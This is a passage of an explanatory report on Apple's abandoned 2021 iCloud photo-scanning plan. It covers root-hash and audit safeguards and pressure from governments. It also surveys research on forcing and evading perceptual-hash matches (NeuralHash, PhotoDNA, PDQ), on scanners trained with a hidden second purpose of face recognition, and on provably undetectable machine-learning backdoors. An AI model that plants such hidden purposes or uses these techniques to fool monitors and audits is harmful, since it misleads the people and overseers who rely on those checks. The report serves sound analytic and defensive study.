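Rescorla accepted the logic but doubted that it gave much assurance in practice. He explained in Educated Guesswork that Apple could give every phone the same list and still target different pictures in different countries. It could put every country's entries into the one list and filter the matches on its servers, for instance by setting the second, secret hash to recognise different pictures for different countries. No phone would contain any trace of that filtering. The matching code might also read different parts of the list depending on where the phone was.

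Another difficulty is that the phone itself reports the root hash. Researchers can study the software Apple distributes and establish that it computes the hash correctly, but a compromised phone could run different software and still display the expected hash. Checking a particular phone requires reading its storage without relying on the phone's own code. Rescorla noted that even this is hard, because a flash drive has its own processor, which could also be compromised.

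Each routine update would have added new abuse images and, to save space, left out a few entries, newly chosen at random. Users would have seen a different root hash every time, with no way to tell an ordinary update from one that retargeted the scanning.

#### Code inspection

Apple relied on security researchers being able to inspect its code for at least five of its assurances about the photo scanner, including the accuracy of the root hash. Most of iOS is closed, so researchers would have had to reverse-engineer it, and Apple had not published the details of NeuralHash. Rescorla thought it was a category error to call one component independently verifiable when buyers have to trust Apple for the rest of the phone. His point partly helps Apple, though, because a customer who already trusts Apple with everything on her phone takes on little extra risk by trusting its scanner.

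Code inspection was also Apple's only support for the claim that nothing else runs, and it covered only code on the phone. Because Apple did not offer end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos in 2021, it could have scanned every uploaded picture on its own servers without changing the phone's code, although Rescorla noted that it apparently did not.

Apple chose to have the phone scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud, and it could reverse that choice. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, called it a "profound misunderstanding" to think the scanner would examine anything else, since it was part of storing photos in iCloud. Educated Guesswork replied that this was the wrong standard. Reviewers needed only the low-resolution copy in the voucher, so the same system could cover photos that never left the phone. Apple could also have altered the functions that other apps use to display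 pictures. Either change would have required a software update, which researchers might have noticed if they were looking.

#### Audit and human review

Apple's audit was meant to close the gap that Bhowmick and colleagues had left open. According to Apple, an auditor could confirm that the list behind a published root hash contained exactly the hashes that the participating organisations had in common. Each organisation would vouch for the complete set it had sent to Apple, without having to give the auditor any hashes or images. In a secure room on its campus, Apple would prove to the auditor that it had combined and blinded the sets correctly.

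Such an audit would be good evidence that Apple had not tampered with the list, but weaker evidence of what the list contained, because the auditor would never see the pictures. If two organisations had both submitted the hash of a protest photograph, the list would still pass. Abelson and colleagues considered the audit poorly specified. They wanted access to the source images for knowledgeable people willing to challenge the operator, and legal protection for those people like that given to the organisations that compile the lists.

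Outsiders would also have had to trust the auditor. Rescorla was surprised that Apple did not offer a zero-knowledge proof that anyone could check, and researchers at Princeton later designed protocols that let the public check such lists. Apple told its retail staff in a memo that an independent auditor would review the system, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*. Privacy advocates still objected, telling Fortune (2021) that the approach itself undermined encryption.

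Human review was the last safeguard, and Apple made a fair case for it. Reviewers would check only whether a photo showed child abuse, not whether it matched an entry on the list. If a hash of some other picture had got past two organisations, the reviewers would see that the picture did not show abuse, file no report and refer the matter to Apple's engineers. The threshold of 30 matches would also help, because a person with a single copy of a banned photograph would fall far short of it.

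This protects users well against an organisation that adds entries without Apple's knowledge. It protects them much less if Apple is cooperating, willingly or not, because the reviewers work for Apple and no outsider sees their decisions. By the time the reviewers looked at an account, Apple would already know whose it was and have low-resolution copies of the matching pictures. Apple promised to refuse any request to report users for anything other than abuse images.

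### Pressure from governments

Much therefore depended on Apple's willingness and ability to refuse demands to scan for other material. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, made this argument in *Apple letting the content-scanning genie out of the bottle* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021). He wrote that cryptography enforced some properties of the system, but only Apple's policy restricted the list to abuse images. The British government might be able to override that policy with a Technical Capability Notice, an order under the country's surveillance law.

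Apple's replies changed over the first days. In the version of its FAQ that 9to5Mac (2021) covered on 9 August, Apple began its answer about whether governments could force it to add other images with "Apple will refuse any such demands." Apple's revised FAQ, *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), repeated the promise and supported it with the two-jurisdiction rule, the identical list on every phone and the possibility of an audit. Apple added that it had previously refused government demands to weaken users' privacy.

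Abelson and colleagues pointed to occasions when Apple had given in to governments. Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and in September 2021 it removed a voting app associated with the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian app store. Neither case involved scanning, but a company that sells phones and employs people in a country can find it hard to defy the government there, whatever it has promised customers elsewhere.

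The changes a government might ask for would be small, such as adding entries to the list, lowering the threshold, or updating the software to scan text and video too. European officials were already discussing client-side scanning for terrorist material as well as child abuse.

There was also a precedent in Green Dam, a filter that the Chinese government required on every PC sold in the country from 2009. Its declared target was pornography, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Apple's design blinded the list to keep abusers from reading it, and this would also have kept researchers from finding a similar entry.

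Abelson and colleagues concluded that the secrecy such a monitor needs is incompatible with accountability, because its purpose can widen with each update out of public view. Their argument is persuasive about the third claim but less so about the others, where Apple offered outsiders more than they get when companies scan photos on their own servers. Those companies can change the list at any time without leaving a root hash or an operating-system release for anyone to examine. But Apple's plan would have provided that extra visibility by putting a scanner on more than a billion personal devices, with part of it within reach of files that their owners had never chosen to upload.

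Lewis granted that Apple would have answered many of her technical objections by publishing all its documents on the first day and letting others verify NeuralHash's error rate. Her moral objection to searching everyone's photos without suspicion would have remained. The two-jurisdiction rule and the published root hash were missing from the original description and appeared a week later, after the criticism. Lewis reasoned that if Apple could strengthen the safeguards within a week under public pressure, it might also weaken them under government pressure. In Open Privacy, she quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who said the only limiting principle was "how much heat Apple can tolerate before it changes its policies".

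### Withdrawal

By late August 2021, researchers had extracted an early version of NeuralHash from iOS and published tools for making collisions. Apple postponed the launch on 3 September. In a statement quoted in PBS's *Apple delays plan to scan iPhones for child sex abuse images* (2021), it cited feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers and promised improvements over the coming months. In October, Abelson and colleagues credited Apple for the delay and for publishing a design that others could evaluate.

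Apple announced no improvements to the plan, and on 7 December 2022 it abandoned it, saying that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data", as MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022) reported. The same day, Apple made end-to-end encryption available for iCloud Photos. For users who turned it on, Apple would no longer hold the keys needed to scan their pictures on its servers.

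Apple gave a fuller explanation the following summer, after Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, told the company she was about to campaign for the plan's return. She argued that the 2021 design had respected users' privacy and would have removed millions of abuse images from iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied in a letter dated 31 August 2023. In it, Apple (2023) said it had concluded that it could not practically build such a system without endangering its users' security and privacy.

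Some of the reasons fit the 2021 design better than others. Neuenschwander warned that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, but did not explain how they could exploit vouchers that even Apple could not read below the threshold. He also mentioned innocent parents who had got into trouble on other platforms over pictures of their babies. But Apple's 2021 FAQ had said that its system was not designed to detect such pictures, because it compared photos only with known abuse images.

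His other argument was one that critics had made. He wrote that scanning for one kind of content could create a desire to search for more, and that building the tool for one government could lead others to demand versions for new types of data. He asked how users could be assured that a surveillance tool "has not been reconfigured to surveil for other content such as political activity". In 2021, Apple had answered that question with the root hash, the two-jurisdiction rule and the audit. Apple mentioned none of them in the letter, so it is unclear whether the company had found a flaw in them or had decided that users would not trust them.

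## Attacks on NeuralHash and other perceptual hashes

Apple's safeguards against retargeting mostly concerned the target list, including who had supplied its entries and whether every phone had the same ones. They depended on each entry matching copies of one picture and almost nothing else. Within weeks of the announcement, outsiders had made NeuralHash match unrelated pictures. Researchers later found the same weakness in the hashes that other companies use.

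### Why a tolerant hash has collisions

A perceptual hash is designed to produce collisions between different files that show the same picture, such as a photo and a resized copy. Collisions are harmful when the pictures look different to a person. These harmful collisions are far easier to find than collisions in a cryptographic hash, because a perceptual hash changes gradually as the picture changes. Anyone who can compute the hash can therefore tell whether an alteration has brought a picture closer to a chosen hash value. With a cryptographic hash, changing one pixel gives a completely different output, so an attacker can't tell whether an alteration has helped.

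A perceptual hash also cannot tolerate every small change. A long enough series of tiny edits turns any picture into any other, so a hash that ignored them all would give every picture the same code. Any useful hash must therefore give different codes to some almost identical pictures, and evasion attacks exploit this.

NeuralHash uses a neural network to reduce each picture to 128 numbers, which act as the coordinates of a point. Ninety-six fixed boundaries divide the space of possible points, and each boundary adds a 0 or a 1 to the hash, depending on which side the point lies on. Pictures whose points fall in the same compartment share a hash, however different they look. A tiny change to a picture can also change its hash if its point lies near a boundary.

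| Hash | Code | Design | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA (Microsoft, 2009) | 144 numbers | Secret, available under a non-disclosure agreement | Over 70 companies, including Cloudflare and Dropbox |
| PDQ (Facebook, 2019) | 256 bits | Published | Facebook, and NCMEC's Take It Down service |
| NeuralHash (Apple, 2021) | 96 bits | Extracted by outsiders | Apple abandoned the photo scanner |

The figure of 70 companies comes from *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024). PDQ, like PhotoDNA, reports a match when two codes differ by less than a set amount, called the match threshold.

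### The extraction of NeuralHash

MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy of NeuralHash on 18 August 2021, after finding the code hidden in iOS 14.3. Another user produced a collision within hours. The next day the computer-vision company Roboflow reported two pairs of different, unaltered pictures that shared a NeuralHash. A few such pairs are consistent with the low error rate Apple had measured, since a million pictures form about 500 billion pairs.

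Apple replied that the extracted code was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret. 9to5Mac added that developers could not cause a false match in the live system without the secret target list. The list's secrecy offered only limited protection because, as Educated Guesswork pointed out, someone who already has a listed abuse image can compute its hash.

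The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier on Security, 2021) that Apple never seemed to have considered how adversaries would treat the system as a whole. This was a little unfair, because Apple had described a defence against deliberate collisions a few days earlier.

### Forced collisions

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) measured how often attempts to create such collisions succeed. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of the real target list. They tried to alter 10,000 other pictures so that each would match the hash of one of the dog photographs, and succeeded with about 91%. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. For each picture,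 the researchers targeted the dog photograph whose hash was already closest, so the success rate may be lower when an attacker has to match one particular entry.

PhotoDNA and PDQ are harder to attack because they are not neural networks, so the usual methods for fooling neural networks do not apply directly. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) took 30 random pairs of pictures for each hash and tried to alter one picture so that its hash matched the other's. They succeeded with all 30 pairs for PDQ, though they often damaged the picture visibly. Their figures for PhotoDNA are inconsistent, with 17 successes out of 30 in the text but success rates of 83% to 90% in the tables, depending on the version of the method.

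The attacks now require less computation. In *Atkscopes*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a single approach against four hashes, with 50 pairs of pictures for each. They forced a match every time for PhotoDNA, PDQ and the older pHash, and at least 92% of the time for NeuralHash. A PhotoDNA collision took about half an hour on an ordinary desktop processor. Prokos's team had needed about four hours with a graphics card, although their altered pictures stayed closer to the originals.

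### What the source image does not settle

These results undermine the most natural way to audit a target list, which is to look at the picture behind each entry. Prokos and colleagues describe an attacker who alters an abuse image so that its hash also matches a lawful picture, such as a political leaflet, and then gets the altered image onto the list. An auditor who opens the source image sees abuse and rightly approves the entry, but the monitor also flags everyone who shares the leaflet. Apple's two-jurisdiction rule might not help, because the attacker could get the same image to organisations in two countries.

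A government might be able to misuse the monitor without changing the list. Struppek and colleagues warn that it could alter political pictures to match existing entries and spread them on social media. The monitor would then flag supporters who had saved them. Auditors of the list would find nothing wrong, because the root hash would stay the same and every entry would still come from an abuse image.

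Both scenarios are still hypothetical. The experiments used ordinary photographs, such as pictures of dogs and kayaks, and did not involve a live monitor. But they show that checking the list's content means checking both what each entry depicts and what it will match. An auditor could look for unexpected matches by running a large collection of lawful pictures against the list. She would still miss matches with lawful pictures outside her collection and with altered pictures not yet in circulation.

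### Thresholds, a second hash and human review

Apple's plan had three defences against forced collisions. One was the account threshold, which meant that anyone trying to frame a user would have had to get about 30 altered pictures into her library. The threshold would have given less protection against a campaign that circulated many altered pictures, because committed supporters might have saved dozens.

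Apple's next defence was the second, secret perceptual hash on its servers. Apple said, in a passage that Educated Guesswork quotes, that it would choose this hash to reject pictures altered to fool NeuralHash. Some evidence suggests this would work. Prokos's team also tried attacking PhotoDNA and PDQ indirectly, by training a neural network to imitate each hash and making pictures that fooled the imitation, but none of those pictures matched under the real hash. An attacker who cannot compute Apple's second hash would face a similar difficulty.

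A second hash protects only against attackers who do not have it. An operator could design a collision that passes both hashes, or give the second hash to a government that wanted to design one. Outsiders could not rule this out because they could not compute the second hash. Struppek and colleagues add that the server needs access to the picture to run the check, which weakens the privacy that encryption is supposed to provide.

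Human review is the last defence, and a good one against crude attacks. On an ordinary photo service, review takes away little of the user's privacy because the company already holds the picture. Prokos and colleagues argue that in an end-to-end encrypted service, a false match does harm even if the reviewer rejects it, because a stranger has seen a private picture. The record of a match can also be valuable to someone inside the company. Prokos and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which US prosecutors accused former Twitter employees of spying on critics of Saudi Arabia.

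### Evasion

Evasion does not make the monitor search for anything new, so it matters for outside checks mainly because it gives operators a reason for secrecy.

Published attacks have very high success rates. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested five hashing algorithms, including PDQ, against an attacker who could compute the hash of any picture but did not know how the algorithm worked. More than 99.9% of the pictures escaped detection while still showing the same content. Struppek's team attacked NeuralHash with three methods, which succeeded on 98% to 100% of 10,000 pictures. The most restricted method changed an average of about 22 pixels out of roughly 130,000. Some ordinary edits in an image editor also changed the hash.

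Changing a single bit of a picture's code evades NeuralHash, because Apple required identical codes. A looser match threshold would force an attacker to alter the picture more, but it would also flag more innocent pictures. Jain's team estimated that a threshold loose enough to make their attack difficult would probably flag more than a billion images a day on a large messaging service. Adding altered copies to the target list would not help much either, because their method produced too many different alterations for an operator to anticipate.

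Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested a newer and more effective defence on eight hashes based on neural networks, a type they say platforms increasingly use. The system adds slight random noise to both pictures, compares them many times and takes the majority result. It also makes an invisible change to each reference picture before publication, to move its hash away from the points where matching fails. Attackers who knew everything about the hash and the defence evaded matching 11.8% of the time on average, down from 98.6% without the defence.

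The defence changes images before publication, which suits a platform protecting its users' own photographs but not the detection of abuse images that were already circulating before anyone added them to a list. Its mathematical guarantee covers only very small alterations, not edits such as cropping or rotation. Sun's team concentrated on evasion. They checked that unrelated pictures did not start to match by accident, but did not test whether an attacker could still force a collision.

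### Recovering information from a hash

The third kind of attack infers information about a picture from its hash. Struppek's team trained a classifier to guess which of 85 categories a picture belonged to from its NeuralHash alone. It was right 8.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for random guessing. A single hash therefore reveals little about its picture, but someone with all the hashes from one person's phone could form a general idea of what the photos show.

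*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* went further by training an image generator to turn hashes back into faces, using 1,000 celebrity portraits and a graphics card from 2015. The reconstructions often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, but were much less accurate in detail. The PDQ hashes of the originals and reconstructions matched on average in between 53% and 61% of their bits, depending on which hash the reconstruction had started from. Two unrelated pictures would match in about half. The generator had also learned only from faces, so it would have produced a face whatever the hash.

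Evidence on PhotoDNA is mixed, because an earlier study concluded that its hashes resist attempts to classify the picture. Even so, a partial likeness can be serious for a victim of abuse. NCMEC runs Take It Down, a service that lets people submit hashes of sexual pictures taken of them as children, and told users that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash. The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 to say this was wrong and had received no reply when they published.

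### Publishing the hash function or protecting it

An operator can publish its hash function while keeping its target list secret, but Microsoft keeps PhotoDNA's function secret too. Prokos and colleagues assume Microsoft does this because it fears that public analysis would make PhotoDNA less effective.

That fear has some basis. In tests by Sun and colleagues, attackers with full knowledge of an undefended hash evaded it 98.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% for attackers without access to its internal workings. Jain's attackers also did not know how the algorithm worked and still succeeded almost every time, though they attacked different algorithms and could compute as many hashes as they liked. Anyone who extracts a scanner from a phone can do the same, so secrecy is more useful for a hash that runs only on a company's servers. But Abelson and colleagues note that attackers have succeeded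 with a limited number of queries, and that an alteration that works against one hash will often work against others.

Secrecy can also fail. By 2021 someone had extracted what appears to be PhotoDNA from forensic software and posted it online, where researchers and abusers could get it.

Keeping the hash function secret makes honest checks difficult. An outsider without the function cannot compute a leaflet's hash to check whether it is on the list, reproduce a reported match, or measure how often innocent pictures match. The researchers who tested PhotoDNA had to rely on the leaked program and guess the match threshold. Prokos's and Zhang's teams both based their guesses on the same set of 157 photographs, yet one threshold was more than twice the other. Nobody outside the companies that use PhotoDNA can say which is closer to the real setting. A published commitment to the secret function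 would not let outsiders run these checks or learn the threshold.

Facebook, by contrast, published its PDQ hash function but kept its target lists private. This allowed Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) to test PDQ independently in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*. They found it almost perfect at recognising resized and converted pictures, but weaker against changes that its documentation treats as deliberate evasion. Publication also let the researchers who studied Take It Down confirm that the service used PDQ. They found PDQ's code on the website, ran their own copy and found that its output matched the part of the hash that the site displayed. They then used the public code to train their reconstruction attack.

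Some proposed defences would make this conflict worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest more complex hashes, with secret or randomly chosen features, so that attackers cannot tell what to target. Sun's method adds new random noise each time it compares two pictures. An outsider who repeated a borderline comparison might get a different answer and could not tell whether the noise or a change to the monitor had caused it.

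## A scanner trained to recognise a person as well as illegal images

Whoever trains a hash function has more freedom than an outsider who forces collisions in it, because a neural network can be trained to do a second task alongside the declared one. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with a scanner that matched copies of listed images as well as an ordinary scanner did, and also flagged new photographs of one chosen person.

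The danger arises because the people who vet the images may not have made the hash function. In the client-side scanning that Abelson and colleagues describe, the service provider selects or creates the matching algorithm and gives it to an organisation such as NCMEC, which returns a list of hashes. Jain and colleagues consider a version in which a government supplies the algorithm and requires messaging companies to install it. The government also sets the match threshold, can get a few illegal-looking images onto the list, and sees the pictures that the scanner flags. Jain and colleagues think this is realistic, because agencies have long sought access to encrypted data and have reportedly weakened a cryptographic standard.

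### Results for ten people

The team used two public collections of pictures. DISC21, which Facebook released for a 2021 competition, provided a million training pictures, another million to stand in for the target list, and 25,000 test pictures, about a fifth of which were copies of pictures on that list. VGGFace2 provided about 2.4 million photographs of 8,514 people, after the team removed duplicates and mislabelled pictures.

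The researchers trained ten models to match copies, and ten more to also recognise one person each, using 100 photographs of that person. Training each model took about 30 hours on two graphics processors, which a government or a company could easily afford.

| Median result | Ordinary models | Dual-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Copied images detected | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Correct matches among reported copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
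| New photographs of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Photographs of other people mistaken for the target, per million | 5.7 | 82.7 |

Adding the second purpose barely reduced the models' performance on the declared one. On a summary score that combines results at every threshold, the dual-purpose models got 59.2 out of 100 and the ordinary ones 59.4. Anyone who tested only how well the models detected copies would have had no reason to suspect the dual-purpose ones.

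The dual-purpose models also did not recognise faces in general. They matched only 0.5% of new photographs of people other than the target, slightly fewer than the ordinary models did. A tester who tried random faces would probably conclude that the scanner could not recognise anyone.

The dual-purpose models mistook other people for the target about 15 times as often as the ordinary models did, but Jain's team argues that nobody would notice, because a scanner with a million entries on its list already flags many innocent pictures. On 1.4 million everyday pictures, about 17% of which contained faces, the complete ordinary system wrongly flagged 2,873 per million and the complete dual-purpose system 2,774.

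Recognition varied considerably between targets and fell when the supplier had fewer photographs. With 50 training photographs instead of 100, the models flagged 54% of new pictures of the target, and with 25 they flagged 35%. Converting the output to a short binary code, as Apple did for NeuralHash, made little difference to recognition. A single model trained on all ten people still flagged about half of the new pictures of them.

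### One entry on the list

The trained model does not flag the target until the list contains an entry that matches her photographs. Adding 100 pictures of her to a list of abuse images would reveal the scheme. The team found that one entry worked nearly as well as 100. That entry could also come from a picture that looked illegal, using a forced collision like those on NeuralHash. The team used pictures of dogs in place of illegal images. With one such entry on the list, the models still flagged 67.2% of new photographs of the target.

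Someone who can change only the hash list has a much harder task. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes using a scanner roughly like a hidden camera in a chosen place. To achieve surveillance rates above 40%, an attacker had to corrupt about 5% of the list. NCMEC reportedly has more than five million hashes, so the same share of its list would be over 250,000 entries. The two experiments had different aims, but the gap suggests how much an attacker gains by controlling the model.

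### The checks it would pass

As with other forced collisions, an auditor who opened the source pictures would approve the list, and the root hash would not change. The model would also match any commitment to it that the operator had published. Every phone would have the same model and list, and no second program would be running. An outsider could have sound evidence of all this while the monitor searched for a person the declared policy never mentions.

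A short code can therefore identify a file of weights exactly, but no similar calculation lists everything the weights will respond to. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) divide the problem into trust in the hash set and trust in the implementation, and accept that technology alone cannot fully resolve either. Jain's scanner needs both a doctored entry and a specially trained model, and an auditor who examined either one separately would find nothing wrong.

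Examining the model's internal activity may not reveal the second purpose. Jain and colleagues compared that activity on pictures with and without faces and saw no noticeable difference. They do not claim that the second purpose is undetectable. An auditor with photographs of the target would soon see that the scanner flags them far more often than photographs of anyone else, but she would first have to know whom to test.

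### Possible replies

People who fear they are targets could test their own photographs if the operator let them run the model against the list and see the results. Apple's design would have prevented this because it didn't reveal to the phone which photos matched.

Testing the scanner on a large collection of faces might also expose its second purpose. At the strictest threshold the team tried, the typical ordinary model made no false matches with the target, while the typical dual-purpose model made about 66 per million photographs of other people. An auditor might notice that many matches with a single list entry if the monitor were as accurate as Apple said NeuralHash was. The experimental scanner's overall error rate was roughly 90,000 times the rate Apple reported, though the two were measured on different pictures and lists. Such a high error rate helps to hide the second purpose,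 but it would also make the scanner hard to use.

Human review would keep the supplier from learning anything if the reviewers were independent of the supplier and reported only abuse. Jain's scenario assumes instead that the supplier sees the flagged pictures, perhaps because they must by law go straight to a public authority. Independent reviewers might also fail to notice that the scanner was flagging a particular person, because at the experimental scanner's error rate, a service as busy as WhatsApp was in 2017 would send them more than 12 million innocent pictures a day.

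Apple's threshold of 30 matches would have protected a stranger who photographed the target once. It would have protected the target less, because about 45 pictures of her in one account would be enough, on average, to pass the threshold.

An operator could also return to a hash such as PDQ, which is not a trained network. The researchers think a second purpose would be harder, though not impossible, to hide in such a hash, and they warn that the switch could produce millions more false positives.

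A more thorough remedy is to have an independent body train the model, or repeat the training to check it. Repeating it is difficult because training relies on random numbers, so two runs produce different weights even without tampering, and an auditor who got a different model would learn little. To reproduce the original exactly, she would need the operator's random numbers and all its training data, which might include abuse images. Even an exact match might not rule out tampering, because a dishonest operator could have chosen the random numbers to suit its purpose.

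### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this last worry is justified for some models. It gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank tests the model on real applications and finds it accurate.

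They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. This definition covers any test an auditor could realistically run.

The theorem covers every classifier when the tester has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read the answers but nothing more. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and secure digital signatures would be impossible without them. A tester without the key cannot find even one input on which the original and backdoored models disagree, so further testing does not help. Someone who could read the whole model might still notice something extra in it.

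When the tester also has the weights and training data (white-box access), the proof covers only two simple kinds of neural network, each with a single hidden layer. For one kind, the proof depends on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as does much quantum-resistant cryptography. For the other, it depends on the assumption that nobody can efficiently find a small group of points, all connected to one another, hidden in a large random graph.

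In the white-box case, the dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The trainer could therefore prove that it ran the procedure correctly and still deliver a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together, as long as at least one was honest. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this works only if the client needs nothing from the trainer but computing power. A client who also relies on the trainer's expertise is much harder to protect, and a messaging company would be in that position if it had to install a government's hash function.

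The theorem does not prove that anyone could hide Jain's face recognition this well. A photograph of the target is an ordinary input that a tester might have, whereas the theorem's backdoor responds to inputs that someone has prepared with the key. In a monitor, the holder of the key could exempt her own pictures or make a harmless picture match, but could not use the backdoor to search everyone's photographs for a face. Exempting pictures or forcing a match would still break the declared policy, and outsiders could not show that either was possible.

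### Follow-up work in 2026

Two papers extend the white-box result to deeper networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers pre-trained image classifiers of several common designs. If a well-studied statistical problem is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a slightly randomised copy of the clean one. On a standard set of small images, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. Across the experiments, three existing detectors did little better than guessing. But the backdoor reduced accuracy on the standard set by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knew the clean model's accuracy might notice the larger losses.

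The other paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), is closer to the problem of hashing. It describes a backdoor that lets the trainer take any input and produce a distant one with nearly the same output. In a perceptual hash, such a pair could be a collision that nobody else could feasibly find. Honestly trained models contain such pairs too, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether the trainer had planted a backdoor. The proof applies to networks with a fixed, random first layer and later layers that roughly preserve distances, a structure that Jain's model does not have.

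Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in one of the two white-box results from 2022. Someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the keyholder's. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the key gives its owner no real advantage.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. It proves that anyone with full access to the model, and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule that activates the backdoor. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theory. But an auditor who suspects nothing has no such examples, and would be no better off than one who did not know whose photographs to test on Jain's scanner.

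Existing detection methods give auditors limited assurance. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarises a multi-year programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The most successful detectors worked backwards from a model to the input that triggers its backdoor, but methods developed for images often failed on text. The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. The programme also found that models develop weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit these like planted ones. A tester who caught a monitor flagging something undeclared might therefore struggle to prove that anyone had intended it.

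### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from an old way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, and a user wants to know 38 + 25. She picks a random number, such as 17, and asks the program for 38 + 17 and 25 − 17. She then asks it to add the two answers, 55 and 8, and gets 63. She never asks for 38 + 25 directly, so a wrong answer stored for that question cannot mislead her. Any of the three answers could be wrong, but all three are right more than half the time, so she repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the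 most common result.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this approach to models whose correct answers roughly follow a simple kind of rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The user needs a model that is accurate on average, which she can test with a random sample. She also needs to know what kind of rule the correct answers follow, which she can often only assume. She does not need to see the weights or trust the supplier.

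That assumption doesn't suit content monitoring, because nobody has a simple formula for whether a photograph shows abuse or a prompt asks for help with a weapon. There are also theoretical obstacles. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With realistic limits on computing power, defending against them is easier than learning the task from scratch, but it becomes impossible if the models are complex enough for an attacker to scramble their workings beyond analysis. Choudhary and colleagues still recommend more research on removal, because they consider detection fundamentally limited.

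Whoever runs the model would also have to carry out the removal. A messaging company that had to install a government's hash function might want to remove the second purpose first, if the law allowed. But an operator that had planted the second purpose itself would have no reason to remove it, and users cannot change a model on the operator's server.

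## Princeton's protocols for public checks on a secret hash list

Users may be able to check a monitor's target list without reading it, even if the monitor runs on somebody else's server and they cannot repair it. Scheffler and colleagues at Princeton University designed three protocols for this in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, released in January 2023 and presented that May at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The protocols let outside organisations certify the list, let the operator prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it, and ensure that people whose pictures matched by mistake eventually find out.

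Few researchers had tried anything similar. For their survey *SoK*, Scheffler and Mayer identified 82 designs for moderating encrypted content in which users must rely on a promise or a secret held by the server. About half mentioned transparency, and only four included a concrete way to achieve it. Those four included Apple's audit and a spam filter called Pretzel, which let users opt out of the scan without the provider being able to tell.

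### The matching systems underneath

The protocols extend private hash matching, which entered the encryption debate in 2021 through two designs. Kulshrestha and Mayer's *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* explores how a messaging service could check encrypted pictures one at a time. In one version, the server learns whether a picture's hash is on the list; in another, whether the hash is within a set number of bits of a listed one.

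The other design, Apple's, is a form of private set intersection. *The Private Set Intersection PSI Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) explains this technique as a way for two parties to find the items their private lists have in common and learn nothing else. The Princeton group wrote its code for Apple's system.

Neither design protects against a bad list. In *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*, Teague and Cohney (2024) told internet engineers in Brisbane that private set intersection has very strong security guarantees, but none for the data that goes into it.

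Outsiders have reason to distrust both the hash set and the implementation, but the operator cannot resolve these doubts by publishing the list. *SoK* defines a standard for the list's secrecy called server privacy, under which a user with realistic computing power should learn nothing beyond the system's responses to content she has chosen. A public check has to convince outsiders of something about the list without helping abusers evade detection.

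| Protocol | Who convinces or informs whom | What stays secret | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Outside organisations convince the public | The hashes and the pictures behind them | 3, and partly 1 |
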